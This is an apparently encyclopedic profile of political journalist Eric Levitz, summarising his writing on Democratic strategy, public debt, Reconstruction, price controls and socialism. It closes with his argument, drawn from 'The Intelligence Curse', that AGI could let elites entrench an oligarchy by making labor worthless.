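# Eric Levitz: political journalist at New York magazine and Vox, and writer on the politics of AI

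## Early career and the years at New York magazine

Eric Levitz is an American political journalist. He has been a senior correspondent at the news site Vox since 2024 and previously wrote for Intelligencer, New York magazine's section on politics, business and technology. Most of his work is about elections, economic policy and the Democratic Party. He has also written about artificial intelligence (AI), asking who would hold power if machines could do most work, whether office jobs are at risk, and how voters will respond. The answers depend on how employers, parties and voters behave, so knowing how an AI model works does not settle them. Levitz had been writing about that behavior for years before he took up AI.

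### Career and titles

It is uncertain when Levitz joined New York and what he did before. In November 2025 he wrote that he had made a living from explainers for a decade, which suggests he started around 2015, though a decade is a round number and he may not have spent all of it at New York and Vox. He was at the magazine by August 2017, when The Majority Report (2017), a left-wing political talk show, introduced him as a writer at Daily Intelligencer, as his section was then called. He argued on the show that Democrats should stop worrying about an "imaginary center," and he returned to the subject at Vox in articles on whether the party should moderate.

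His titles at the magazine included associate editor and senior writer. Bunk, a site that collects writing on American history, lists Intelligencer articles by Levitz from January 2019 to December 2021, then one for Vox in July 2024. He had moved to Vox by 29 May 2024, when the public radio station WNYC listed him as a senior correspondent there. Vox Media, which owns Vox, has also owned New York since 2019, according to New York Magazine's *About Us* page.

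Much of what he wrote for Intelligencer was explainer journalism, which condenses news and research into an account a general reader can follow. The writer of an explainer usually has no scoop, but reads the book, the polling or the economics papers, finds the mechanism that matters and sets it out in order and in plain language. Levitz's explainers also tend to argue a thesis. In January 2019 he defended the idea that billionaires threaten democracy by arguing that America's founders thought so too. That March he went through every defense of the Electoral College and rejected them all. The host of The Dig, in the podcast episode *Contradictions with Eric Levitz*, praised this kind of "deeply contextualized analysis" as hard to find on mainstream news sites.

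Four pieces from 2020 and 2021 give a fair idea of Levitz's range. They cover elections, public debt and the history of the American South. None is about automation or AI, but two make arguments that depend on the bargaining power of labor, meaning the influence workers have over employers and governments because their work is needed.

### Why Democrats win and lose

In July 2020 the magazine published *David Shor's Unified Theory of American Politics* (Levitz, 2020), a long interview with Shor, a Democratic data analyst who had worked for Barack Obama. The consulting firm Civis Analytics had recently fired Shor after he tweeted research suggesting that nonviolent protests help Democrats and violent ones help Republicans. Shor would not discuss the firing and talked instead about why his party kept losing voters it needed.

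Shor partly blamed the party's own staff. The American Conservative's *David Shor And Whiteshifting America* reprints the exchange, in which Levitz suggests that upper-middle-class pollsters may have overlooked a flaw in their surveys because the results confirmed their view of the world. Shor agreed, saying that campaigns want to win but their staff are highly ideological and talk themselves into strategic mistakes. He said that his own team used machine learning but gave simple advice: buy cheap advertising in close states near election day, talk about popular issues and keep quiet about unpopular ones.

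He also offered a historical explanation, which the technology writer Gruber (2020) highlighted for his readers. After the Second World War, college-educated professionals made up perhaps 4 percent of the electorate. They ran both parties and the media and held more cosmopolitan values than everyone else, but neither party could win by campaigning on those values, so elections centered on economic disagreements within the elite. By 2020, graduates made up about 35 percent of voters, and center-left politicians could say in public what they had long believed and still win, at least in primaries and cities. As they did, voters without degrees moved to the right in both Europe and the United States.

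Shor's advice rests on his estimate that elected Democrats would score to the left of 90 to 95 percent of the public on a survey that counted how often people chose the more liberal of two policies on issues such as guns, abortion, unions and health care. It also rests on his claim that most people mix liberal and conservative views. They may oppose abortion and want higher taxes, for example, while educated people who follow politics closely tend to take one side's position on every issue. Shor cited work by the political scientist David Broockman showing that "moderate" voters often have this kind of mix and hold few middling opinions.

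Such voters can support either party, depending on which issues a campaign makes prominent. Shor's example was the 2016 election, in which, he thought, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump held basically the same positions that Obama and Mitt Romney had held four years earlier. But both sides talked more about immigration and less about health care, so people's votes came to track their views on immigration more closely and their views on health care less.

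In Shor's models of how voters shifted between 2012 and 2016, education was the best individual predictor. Graduates swung toward the Democrats and non-graduates swung away. When he added answers to survey questions about race, such as whether white people lose jobs to nonwhite people, education no longer predicted the shift. White non-graduates who gave few resentful answers had moved toward the Democrats, and white graduates who gave many had moved away. Shor concluded that racism, rather than the party's embrace of free-market economics, had driven the shift. He anticipated the objection that graduates simply know which answers sound bad, and pointed out that Trump's support in the Republican primaries was also higher in places where people searched Google for racist terms more often.

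This is weaker evidence against the economic explanation than Shor suggested. The models show who switched, but not how those people formed their attitudes. Someone whose town has lost its main employer may well become more likely to agree that other groups are taking the jobs.

Shor still wanted to win these voters back. If he were running for office, he would say that Democrats had lost them by failing to embrace economic populism. He did not think this was true, but he thought it was a good message. White voters without degrees are on average conservative on immigration and center-left on economics, supporting universal health care and a higher minimum wage. Shor therefore thought Democrats should talk about those economic policies and, in practice, avoid talking about immigration.

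The Scholar's Stage blog post *How To Win An Election* admired the interview but raised a serious objection. Parties shape public opinion as well as appeal to it, so why should leaders avoid an unpopular position if the public will follow them? Shor had said in the interview that this depends on the voters. About a fifth of the electorate trusts Democratic leaders enough to change its views when they do, which is how a slogan like "Abolish ICE" (the immigration enforcement agency) can go from 10 percent support to 30. Swing voters trust neither party, and when Democrats adopt the slogan, these voters become Republicans instead of adopting it too. Shor also pointed to gay marriage. Support for it rose steadily from the late 1980s, fell when it became a campaign issue in 2004, and returned to its earlier trend after the campaign. The example suggests that campaigns are bad at changing minds,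 but it also shows that minds change a great deal over a couple of decades, so activists outside campaigns have reason to take up causes that Shor would tell a candidate to avoid.

Later evidence supports the diagnosis. Zingher (2026) finds that Democrats have come to rely more on college graduates, who are more numerous and more loyal to the party than they were, while the party's support among people without degrees has collapsed. Shor had also told Levitz that Black and Hispanic voters were trending Republican, in a passage that the economist Scott Sumner quoted in *David Shor's views on politics* on his blog, The Money Illusion. Shor saw no obvious reason for the trend, but guessed that as cultural issues grew more prominent, people without degrees would vote more alike whatever their race.

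The advice, which came to be called popularism, is harder to judge. In June 2025 The Nation (2025) quoted the journalist David Dayen as saying that in 2024 Shor had more money than anyone ever to test a theory of politics, and "failed miserably." But Matthew Yglesias had already written in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that almost nothing a campaign does has more than a small effect, which is a difficulty for Shor as well as his critics. If that is right, we can learn little from a single defeat about whether the advice was good.

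### Public debt and weak labor

Three weeks after the Shor interview, Levitz turned from elections to the economy in *A Historian of Economic Crisis on the World After COVID-19* (Levitz, 2020), an interview with Adam Tooze, who has written histories of the Nazi economy and the 2008 financial crash. Tooze thought the pandemic had discredited the idea that a government, like a household, must not borrow too much or its lenders will punish it. In a crisis, he said, owners of capital have to put their money somewhere safe, which means government debt.

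Levitz asked why governments had gained an advantage over their lenders. Tooze gave three reasons. Workers had become too weak to push up wages and prices, so investors had less cause to fear inflation. Central banks had become willing to buy government bonds when private investors sold them. Global demand for safe assets had also outgrown the supply.

The exchange shows how Levitz worked explanation into an interview. When Tooze alluded to class conflict as a cause of inflation, Levitz explained one way this might work. A Dairy Queen employee who gets an extra dollar spends it on groceries, while Warren Buffett invests it. When an economy pays its workers well, more money therefore chases the same goods, and government deficits are more likely to push prices up. Levitz then pointed out that two of Tooze's reasons were not quite the same. If strong labor used to cause inflation, the old limits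 on borrowing were real and depended on a balance of power between classes, but if the central bank could have bought the bonds all along, the limits were a political choice. Tooze agreed that the two reasons were distinct.

Levitz returned to this subject in October 2021 in *Neoliberalism Died of COVID. Long Live Neoliberalism!*, an essay on Tooze's book *Shutdown*. He uses Tooze's definition of neoliberalism as the practice of moving economic decisions from legislatures to markets, courts and central banks. Neoliberalism's defenders had warned that elected politicians with control of money would spend recklessly and cause inflation, and Levitz calls what happened in 2020 their nightmare.

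In March of that year, frightened investors pulled cash out of the money markets that firms depend on for short-term loans. Mutual funds needed dollars to pay departing customers. Selling their riskier holdings would have meant huge losses, so they sold US Treasury bonds. Governments in emerging markets sold Treasuries too, because their own borrowers had debts to pay in dollars. With so many sellers at once, Treasuries, the world's safest asset, began to lose value, which gave other holders a reason to sell before the price fell further. On 23 March the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many Treasuries as needed, and the price steadied. The developed countries of the OECD issued $11 trillion in new debt by the end of the year, and their borrowing costs fell because central banks were buying so much of it.

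Levitz argued that the theory was dead but the system it had justified survived. Central banks had rescued the economy in ways that raised the prices of stocks and other assets, and most of that gain went to the minority who own them. Emergency spending kept people out of poverty, and the US poverty rate fell during the pandemic, but the class hierarchy stayed as it was. Governments took on little new authority over investment, even in public health, where the case for it was overwhelming. The International Monetary Fund estimated that spending $50 billion to vaccinate the world would return $9 trillion by 2025, but rich countries did not put up the money.

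Levitz follows Tooze in attributing the lack of reform to the weakness of labor. If unions had still been strong, central bankers would have feared a wage-price spiral and would not have kept interest rates so low, so the rescue itself depended on labor's weakness. Voters did not ask for much more either. Levitz notes that a majority in Illinois, a heavily Democratic state, had just rejected a progressive income tax, and he describes the typical voter as a 50-year-old with a mortgage.

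The essay's treatment of inflation dated quickly. Levitz calls public concern about inflation "mild" and writes as though money no longer limited what governments can do. US inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, even though unions were still weak, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply. Supply shortages and the war in Ukraine explain some of that inflation, but weak labor protected against it less than the essay's argument required.

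### The dispute over Reconstruction

Levitz's December 2021 polemic "The Authoritarian Right's 1877 Project" attacks "Reconstruction Revisionism," a column by Helen Andrews in *The American Conservative*. Reconstruction was the period after the Civil War when Black Southerners had extensive political rights under Northern Republican protection. Levitz's title refers to the year white-supremacist rule returned and plays on the *New York Times*'s 1619 Project about slavery. Andrews called Reconstruction "objectively bad." She said its governments were uniquely corrupt and that historians who admire it are following Marxists such as W.E.B. Du Bois and Eric Foner for political reasons.

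In History News Network's *The Right's 1877 Project*, a long extract from the article, Levitz begins by agreeing with Andrews that corruption was widespread, and adds that Foner says so too. Historians disagree about the cause. In Foner's account, the war had ruined the Southern economy and private investors stayed away, so state governments had to pay for the railroads. Officials who often had few other ways to make a living then controlled large sums, and companies and towns competed for their favor. Former Confederates who opposed Reconstruction also took part, co-writing the North Carolina law that handed millions to railroad swindlers, one of the scandals Andrews cites.

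The older explanation, from the historians known as the Dunning School, was that Black people were not ready to vote or govern. Levitz concedes that Andrews never says this, but he argues that her column depends on it, because corruption can condemn Reconstruction only if a less corrupt order would have replaced it, and what replaced it was white supremacy. The historian John Fea read the column the same way in *The 1877 Project?* (2021): "It sure sounds like the Dunning School to me." Andrews could answer that a government may be bad even if its successor is worse. That would justify the word "bad," but it would not explain why anyone who admires the attempt at interracial democracy must have an ulterior motive.

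## Political and economic writing at Vox since 2024

Levitz joined Vox in the first five months of 2024. The podcast host Sean Illing had earlier introduced him as a features writer for Intelligencer in *Why we can't just blame capitalism for everything*. He was writing for Vox by 28 May 2024, when Hot Air (2024), a conservative blog, commented on one of his Vox articles.

When Levitz moved from New York to Vox, he stayed within Vox Media, which had agreed to merge with New York's publisher in September 2019. Benton (2019), in *Vox Media and New York magazine isn't a marriage*, praised the merger because the two companies had similar values and mostly did different things. In May 2026 Vox Media agreed to sell both publications to Lupa Systems, the media company of James Murdoch, Rupert Murdoch's younger son. According to Noveck (2026), in *James Murdoch vows 'ambitious journalism and agenda-setting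 conversations'*, the sale covered about half of Vox Media, including its podcasts but not The Verge or SB Nation, and the chief executive, Jim Bankoff, was to stay on.

Levitz's beat changed little, and he argues with progressives at least as often as with conservatives.

### Voters who pay little attention

The article Hot Air noticed was about Joe Biden's weak polling among young, Black and Latino voters. Levitz considered whether Biden was losing people who distrust institutions in general. If so, he wrote, the president was "actually in worse shape than polls suggest."

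The reason is that distrustful people are less likely to answer surveys, and the census does not show how many of them there are. It does show how many young Latino men there are, so if too few respond to a poll, the pollster can give more weight to those who do. The poll can then include the right share of young Latino men and still miss the ones who have turned against the president. Hot Air, which otherwise considers Vox "always wrong," agreed with Levitz on this point.

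Biden then performed badly in a debate with Donald Trump on 27 June, and Democrats argued over whether to replace him. In "The Arguments for Biden 2024 Keep Getting Worse," which Bunk dates to 9 July, Levitz rejected the claim that history told the party to keep its nominee. People making that claim usually cited Harry Truman in 1952 and Lyndon Johnson in 1968, who each gave up on another term before their party lost the election. But both presidents were already unpopular and fighting unpopular wars. Presidents tend to withdraw when their party is in trouble, so defeats after withdrawals are not evidence that withdrawing caused them. Kamala Harris's loss that November has the same flaw as evidence, since nobody knows how Biden would have done.

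Levitz wrote about inattentive voters again after Democrats easily won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025, arguing that Trump's coalition could unravel. Raw Story's *Republicans saw their nightmare of a Trumpless future in 2025 election blowout* (2025) quotes his summary of the Trump years: "Highly politically engaged Americans moved left, while the disengaged moved right." Disengaged people often vote only for president, so this shift helps Republicans in presidential years and hurts them in other years.

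Suppose 60 of every 100 voters in a presidential election follow politics closely. The Democrat wins 55 percent of them but only 40 percent of the other 40 voters. That gives the Democrat 33 votes plus 16, and the Democrat loses with 49 percent. Two years later, all the engaged voters turn out but only half of the others do. The Democrat now gets 33 votes plus 8, out of 80, and wins with 51 percent, although nobody has changed sides.

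Levitz described a "nightmare scenario" for Republicans in which this second electorate becomes the normal one. College graduates who left the party over Trump would stay with the Democrats, and working-class voters who came for Trump would stop voting once he was gone. Levitz added that Republican voters are spread across the states in a way that helps the party in the Senate, so Democrats could gain votes and still lack power. Off-year elections are also limited evidence for the theory, because disengaged voters always skip them. The 2028 presidential election will be the first since 2012 without Trump on the ballot.

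### Should Democrats moderate?

Levitz disagrees with progressives most persistently about moderation, which means moving closer to the median voter's positions to win more elections. In *The big contradiction in progressive thinking about Trump* (2025), a Vox article from 26 September reposted by QOSHE, he begins by saying that many progressives believe both that Trump has brought American democracy to the brink and that Democrats should not moderate any of their positions to get him out of power. Levitz cites the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who had argued that people so alarmed should be willing to compromise. If democracy is at stake, better odds of winning seem well worth giving up an unpopular position on energy or immigration.

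The two beliefs can be consistent, though. A progressive may think some concessions, such as giving up a minority's rights, would bring about part of what they fear from Trump. Or they may think moderation does not win votes, so the concessions would gain nothing. Whether moderation wins votes is an empirical question, which Levitz took up in October 2025 in an interview with Simon Bazelon, principal author of a new report for the centrist group Welcome.

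*Deciding to Win* (Bazelon, Pope and Kerr, 2025) grew out of talks among centrist Democrats after the 2024 defeat. According to Semafor, it suggests that the influence of "highly educated and affluent voters" may explain why the party became so closely associated with left-wing politics. David Shor had told Levitz much the same in 2020. Its remedy is also close to Shor's. According to Washington Monthly (2025), Bazelon defines moderation by public opinion rather than by the older practice of compromising between the parties. Under this definition, a candidate would keep supporting a higher minimum wage if voters like it and change the positions they dislike, whereas a candidate who always compromised would also drop some popular liberal policies.

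Left-wing critics attacked the report at once. Regunberg (2025) pointed out in The Nation that billionaires fund Welcome and that its founder wears a sports jersey bearing the name of Joe Manchin, a conservative Democratic former senator from West Virginia. Common Dreams complained that the group spends its money on slick advertising, which enriches consultants, and that the report disparages canvassing. These are reasons to be suspicious of Welcome, but they do not show that candidates who follow its advice lose elections.

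The messaging consultant Anat Shenker-Osorio has a better argument. She told The New Republic that people's beliefs about Democrats come from "what is said about them" rather than from what Democrats say. Republicans call Chuck Schumer a socialist, and they called Biden one despite his long career as a senator friendly to credit card companies. If opponents will call a Democrat a radical regardless of record, moderating upsets supporters without reassuring anyone. Levitz's own writing on distrustful and inattentive voters makes this more plausible, since such people are unlikely to read a candidate's platform.

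But if positions never reached voters, moderates would do no better than other Democrats in the same places. Manchin won re-election in 2018 by about three points in a state that Trump had carried by 42 in 2016. He had been governor and was well known, so his success is weaker evidence of what an unknown candidate could do by copying his positions. Most candidates are unknown and have to run on their party's reputation. Shenker-Osorio's argument therefore seems stronger against a candidate quietly adjusting a few positions before an election than against changing the whole party's reputation, which takes years and depends partly on how Democrats govern.

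In another 2025 interview for Vox, *Have the past 10 years of Democratic politics been a disaster?*, Levitz discussed governing with Matthew Yglesias, who co-founded Vox. Yglesias thought criminal justice was probably the party's most damaging issue because it affected both life in Democratic cities and the party's image. The murder rate had fallen since 2021, but people still worried about shoplifting and public disorder, and he expected trust on these issues to be hard to rebuild. He also thought Democrats could change course without giving up much, because leniency toward criminals is not what draws people to progressive politics. Levitz replied with the objection he expected from the left, as he had done with Shor and Adam Tooze at New York magazine.

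### Charlie Kirk's killer

Levitz also criticized progressives for believing what suited them. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Trump blamed the left, and his allies promised a crackdown. Many progressives responded that the killer was on the far right, perhaps a follower of Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who had long attacked Kirk as too moderate. That month, Levitz wrote against those who insisted that the killer was on the far right.

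The evidence pointed away from the far-right theory. Prosecutors said the suspect's mother had told police he had moved to the left over the previous year. They also said he had written in a message that he had "had enough" of Kirk's hatred. That theory depended on his conservative family and ambiguous jokes from internet culture.

Progressives did not need the theory to resist the crackdown. Sharing some of the killer's views does not make millions of people responsible for the murder, whichever side he was on. By insisting that he was right-wing, progressives partly accepted that his politics did matter in this way, and they based their defense on a claim that the police could disprove. The belief persisted, and National Review's *The Durability of the Left's Comforting Myths* (2026) reports that a CNN guest repeated it in late January 2026. The conservative magazine treats the episode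 as typical of the left, but one guest is not enough evidence for that.

### Tariffs and price controls

On economic policy, Levitz has mostly written about the cost of living. In August 2025 he discussed on WNYC why Trump's new tariffs could be hard to "dislodge." Tariffs bring in revenue that a later government would have to replace, and the companies they protect will lobby to keep them. The Supreme Court struck down many of these tariffs in February 2026. Vox then published Levitz's "The Supreme Court's tariff decision could save you $1,000," with a subtitle calling the ruling "a huge favor" to Trump. The idea is that tariffs raise prices, which voters blame on the president, so striking them down helps him politically unless he brings them back by other means.

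Democrats had their own popular but doubtful answer to high prices, which was to control them. In November 2025 Zohran Mamdani won the New York mayoralty after promising to freeze rents on about a million apartments, and Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity bills. Levitz argued against price controls later that month in an article partly preserved as QOSHE's *Should the government just ban high prices?* (2025). He begins with most economists' view that the best way to make things cheaper is to make more of them. Zoning laws that forbid apartment towers, for example, keep housing scarce and rents high. He prefers taxing the rich and giving cash to people who still cannot afford what they need.

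An imaginary town shows the reasoning. At a rent of $2,000 a month, landlords offer 800 apartments and 800 households want them. For every $100 the rent falls, landlords withdraw 30 apartments, perhaps to sell them, and 40 more households start looking. If the town caps the rent at $1,500, landlords offer 650 apartments and 1,000 households want one. The 650 tenants save $500 a month each, but 350 households can't find an apartment, and the town has 150 fewer rented homes than before.

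Suppose the town changes its zoning instead, and builders can offer 350 more apartments at any given rent. The rent again falls to $1,500, but this time there are 1,000 apartments for the 1,000 households that want them. Cash alone would work less well. If it let 70 more households look for an apartment at any given rent, the rent would rise to $2,100 and only 30 more households would find a home. Levitz's proposals therefore depend on each other, because cash determines who can afford housing, but without new construction landlords take part of it through higher rents.

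The best reply from the left is that new apartments take years to build, and people have to pay the rent this month. In the short run, landlords may have little choice but to keep all 800 apartments on the market. In that case, a cap saves 800 tenants $500 each at the landlords' expense. Jayakumar (2024), in *Sometimes You Just Have to Ignore the Economists*, reproduces a version of this argument about snowblowers. If a rare blizzard lets shops double their prices, nobody will build a snowblower factory, because the snow will have melted before it opens, so the high price only moves money from the public to the sellers.

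This is a good argument for caps in short emergencies, although somebody still has to decide who gets the scarce snowblowers. It is a weaker argument for capping rents and electricity prices, because those shortages last for years and investors respond to what they expect to earn. Supporters of controls answer that public money can replace the private investment that a freeze drives away. City Journal, a conservative magazine, quotes a *New York Times* op-ed that proposed a freeze on electric bills "paired with government investments" in solar, wind and other clean energy.

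City Journal concedes that this could lower electricity prices, but objects that the government would only be taking the money from somewhere else. Levitz can hardly make the same objection, since he wants to take money from the rich and spend it on others. He would object instead that a government willing to pay for new power plants can do so without a freeze and send cash to households that cannot pay their bills. A freeze helps the owner of a heated swimming pool more than a family in a small apartment. But it offers speed and a promise that voters can easily understand, which matters to a party that wants to win elections. If moderation is defined by public opinion, as Bazelon defines it, some popular left-wing economic ideas count as moderate, including ones that Levitz thinks are bad.

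### Socialism or Sweden

Mamdani is a democratic socialist, and Levitz joked after the election that American socialists had "seized the commanding heights of New York City," a line quoted in *Bhaskar Sunkara vs. Eric Levitz on Market Socialism*. Lenin used "commanding heights" for the big industries that a socialist state should own, none of which belong to a New York mayor. In November 2025, Levitz debated Bhaskar Sunkara, the founder of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, on whether socialists should still want the state to own such industries. While at *New York* magazine, he had discussed with Illing whether the left should seek revolution or reform.

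Sunkara defends market socialism, in which firms still compete for customers but capitalists no longer own them. Chibber (2026), in *How Socialism in the 21st Century Could Work*, argues that such a system could avoid the failures of fully planned economies, and that markets existed before capitalism and will exist in some form after it. Sunkara, Ben Burgis and Mike Beggs planned to publish *The Blueprint*, a book on how a socialist economy could work, in September 2026, according to Savage (2026), in *Time for Socialism ft. Bhaskar Sunkara*.

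Levitz asked why anyone should risk market socialism when Sweden's model works. In Sweden, private owners run most companies, unions bargain over pay for most workers, and high taxes pay for health care, education and pensions. No rich country has tried running its economy without capitalists. Workers who share their firm's profits may be slow to hire, since each new colleague takes a share. If public banks decide which firms get money, politicians may steer it to their friends. Market socialists have proposals for both problems, but a country could test them only by trying them on everyone at once.

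Socialists usually answer that Sweden's arrangement is unstable, because company owners can use their wealth to undo it. Sweden's history offers some support for this view. In 1976 its main union federation backed a plan to make large companies issue new shares every year to worker-controlled funds, which would eventually have given the funds a majority of the shares. Businesses campaigned hard against the plan. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a center-right government abolished the funds in the early 1990s. Sweden also abolished its wealth tax in 2007.

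Even so, most Swedish workers still belong to a union and the welfare state is still large, so the owners have won back only part of what they gave up. Socialists would also have to overcome the same owners to establish their system, and the owners would fight harder because they would have more to lose. These points favor Levitz's side of the debate. But in his 2021 essay on Tooze, he blamed the lack of reform after the pandemic on the weakness of labor, and Sweden built its model when unions were strong. His case for Sweden therefore assumes that workers can gain similar bargaining power and keep it.

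## The argument that AI could entrench an oligarchy

In "The most likely AI apocalypse," which Vox published in November 2025, the month of the debate with Sunkara, Levitz considered how workers might permanently lose their bargaining power. He began with his own job, which is writing explainers. He had recognized that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could do much of that work.

Levitz is concerned about what would happen if machines could do both journalists' jobs and the other jobs they might look for after losing them. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a machine that can outperform humans at all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition requires only that a system outperform humans at "most economically valuable work."

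Levitz argues that elites conceded votes, schools and union rights partly because they needed workers. A factory owner whose workers strike has to negotiate, because the factory makes nothing until they come back. AGI would make most labor nearly worthless, so a strike would cost the owner nothing. The people who controlled the machines would then have little material reason to share what the machines produced. Everyone else could still threaten to revolt, but automated surveillance could find the organizers early, and a ruler with automated weapons would not have to rely on soldiers to fire on a crowd. The Tsar fell in February 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at protesters.

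### The intelligence curse

Levitz draws on *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in April 2025. Economists usually think of AI as a tool that makes people more productive, like the plow or the steam engine. Drago and Laine think AGI will be more like oil. They expect AGI to take immense capital to produce, and they think the few companies and states that control it will be able to make money from it without relying on the public.

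Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its citizens' work. Many such countries suffer from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more corruption. Drago and Laine claim that AGI would cause a similar "intelligence curse" by removing elites' reasons to invest in ordinary people.

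For example, suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. If it taxes those earnings at 30 percent, it gets back $150,000, a profit of $50,000. If AGI then cuts the market value of the child's skills by 90 percent, the government gets back only $15,000. It might still pay for the education out of kindness or because parents vote, but it would lose money.

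Companies have similar incentives. Drago and Laine mention the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley firms offer programmers who could easily work elsewhere. They expect firms to stop hiring junior staff first, then to lay off people at higher and higher levels as AI improves, because firms that keep their human staff will lose to firms that don't. In their most speculative scenario, even the chief executive loses their job.

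A common reply is that people will always want humans to do certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents would prefer a human teacher, but they doubt that anyone with money would still have a reason to fund the school. They also don't think companies need ordinary customers. The owners of land, power plants, data centers and robots could trade with one another, and cafes would close because too few people could afford coffee.

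AGI would not necessarily make labor worthless, however. A machine could outperform humans at all cognitive tasks and still be unable to fix a pipe. Drago and Laine themselves think that robotics is further off than AGI, and that companies may keep paying people for manual work until robots improve. Plumbers might even earn more in the meantime, because people in a richer economy would want more buildings and machines. The last step of Levitz's argument has the same problem. Software can read everyone's messages, but a government would need robots or drones to replace soldiers. The oligarchy he describes therefore requires advanced robotics as well as AGI, and workers would keep some leverage until the robotics arrived.

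### Congo and Norway

Levitz uses two countries to show what can happen when wealth does not depend on most people's work. The Democratic Republic of Congo has about $24 trillion in minerals, or more than $200,000 for each of its roughly 110 million people, yet over 70 percent of them live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway is also rich in natural resources, and its people are among the best off in the world. Levitz argues that this is because Norway had egalitarian institutions before it found oil in 1969. Universal suffrage, strong unions and a national pension system allowed the public to claim a share of the money.

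If that is right, countries should try to become more like Norway before AGI arrives. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, likewise expects existing inequality in the United States to magnify the harm AI does. He asks readers to imagine that the technology had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, when American incomes were much more equal.

The two countries are weaker evidence than they first appear. Congo's $24 trillion is the value of minerals still in the ground, which produce no income until someone mines them. Drago and Laine quote a passage in which the World Bank blames Congo's misery on a long history of conflict, instability and authoritarian rule, and war can keep a country poor whether or not its rulers need workers.

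Norway is also a weaker precedent for AGI than Levitz needs. Drago and Laine put oil's share of Norwegian state revenue at about 30 percent, and mining's share in Congo at about a third. These shares are too similar to explain why one population is rich and the other poor, which supports Levitz's emphasis on institutions. But they also mean that most of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from other sources, including taxes on people's work. Norway shows that a democracy can survive an oil boom while it still needs its workers, but no country has shown that a democracy can survive once it no longer needs them.

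Drago and Laine take a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and between 1995 and 2014 both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

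Neither ruler answered to voters or needed a skilled population to get rich, but Sultan Qaboos of Oman built clinics anyway. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so they spend on the public when they think they are in danger. Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a communist-backed rebellion and had good reason to buy his subjects' loyalty.

Oman is therefore evidence against the idea that elites share wealth only when they need labor. It also makes the last step of Levitz's argument more important. If fear of revolt can make an autocrat generous, people whose work has no economic value may still get hospitals and pensions, but they would lose that protection too if machines made revolt hopeless.

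### Votes without workers

In democracies, people can also protect themselves by voting for a share of the wealth. Whether they could keep doing so depends on why they have the vote. If elites granted it only because they needed workers, it may not last once they no longer do. But countries also extended the vote because they wanted soldiers, because parties competed for new supporters, and because reformers changed people's minds about who deserved it. Drago and Laine likewise partly credit liberal ideas and growing wealth for how modern states treat their people, and AI would presumably increase wealth.

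Retired people are a difficulty for the argument. They no longer sell their labor, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. Levitz could answer that retired people live among workers who hope to retire one day and whose taxes the government needs. Pensions therefore don't show that voters would do well if nobody worked.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, a podcast host, raised a related objection in a December 2025 interview with Rose Hadshar, who studies the concentration of power at the research group Forethought. Qureshi asked why a country like the United States would accept losing the vote just because the economy had changed, when people had spent decades campaigning for it.

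Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote. In the future she described, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely on biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so every candidate approves of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in and shape what the public believes.

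Hadshar's version is an oligarchy, but a much more comfortable one than Drago and Laine expect, because politicians still have to buy votes. Drago and Laine think most people could end up relying on charity or unable to earn enough to live on.

Hadshar's version seems more plausible for existing democracies, mainly because sharing the wealth would cost so little. Paying every American $20,000 a year would cost about $6.8 trillion, or more than a fifth of the country's current output. If AGI made the economy ten times larger, the same payment would cost about 2 percent of output. Even if elites had little reason to share, they would not have much reason to fight over 2 percent. Drago and Laine object that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals. That worry is serious if the tax is large, but much less so at 2 percent. Still, people who live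 on such a payment could not easily object if the government reduced it or did something else they hated.

Another objection is that elites are not a single group, so those who stand to lose might unite to stop a tiny group from taking control. Hadshar acknowledges that almost everyone would lose in that case, including some of today's elites and people at AI companies that fall behind. But she is not counting on them to unite, because people have not suddenly become sensible in the past when the powerful were competing for advantage.

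Much of the process would not require elites to cooperate. Each company that replaces its staff does so to save money, whatever other companies intend. Today, someone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many people to go along with it, and Hadshar expects AI to remove that limit. Cooperation matters more once a few groups have most of the power. A group that was losing to the others might then promise the public a bigger share in return for support, as political parties have often done. This would work only if the public still had something useful to offer, which depends on whether elections still decide anything.

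Qureshi also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both eventually fell. Hadshar answered that both had rivals, which outcompeted the Soviet Union and conquered Nazi Germany. A single world power would have no rivals, and several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves. She does not know whether the technology will allow such a deal. Levitz's argument does not depend on the answer, because the oligarchy he describes could be very bad without lasting forever.

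### Spreading the ownership of AI

Levitz discusses three ways to avoid this future. Developers could build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu have urged. More people could own the capital that AI makes valuable. And governments could become more accountable to the public.

An AI system that helps a nurse diagnose common illnesses, for example, makes the nurse's work more valuable, so hospitals have a reason to hire nurses and treat them well. This works best before AGI, because once a machine can diagnose every illness better than the nurse can, adding a nurse may only slow it down. Drago and Laine therefore want AI that augments people in the short term and, later, AI systems that answer to individual users. Drago has a commercial interest in the idea as co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs. He discussed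 the company's "privacy-preserving approach" on the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

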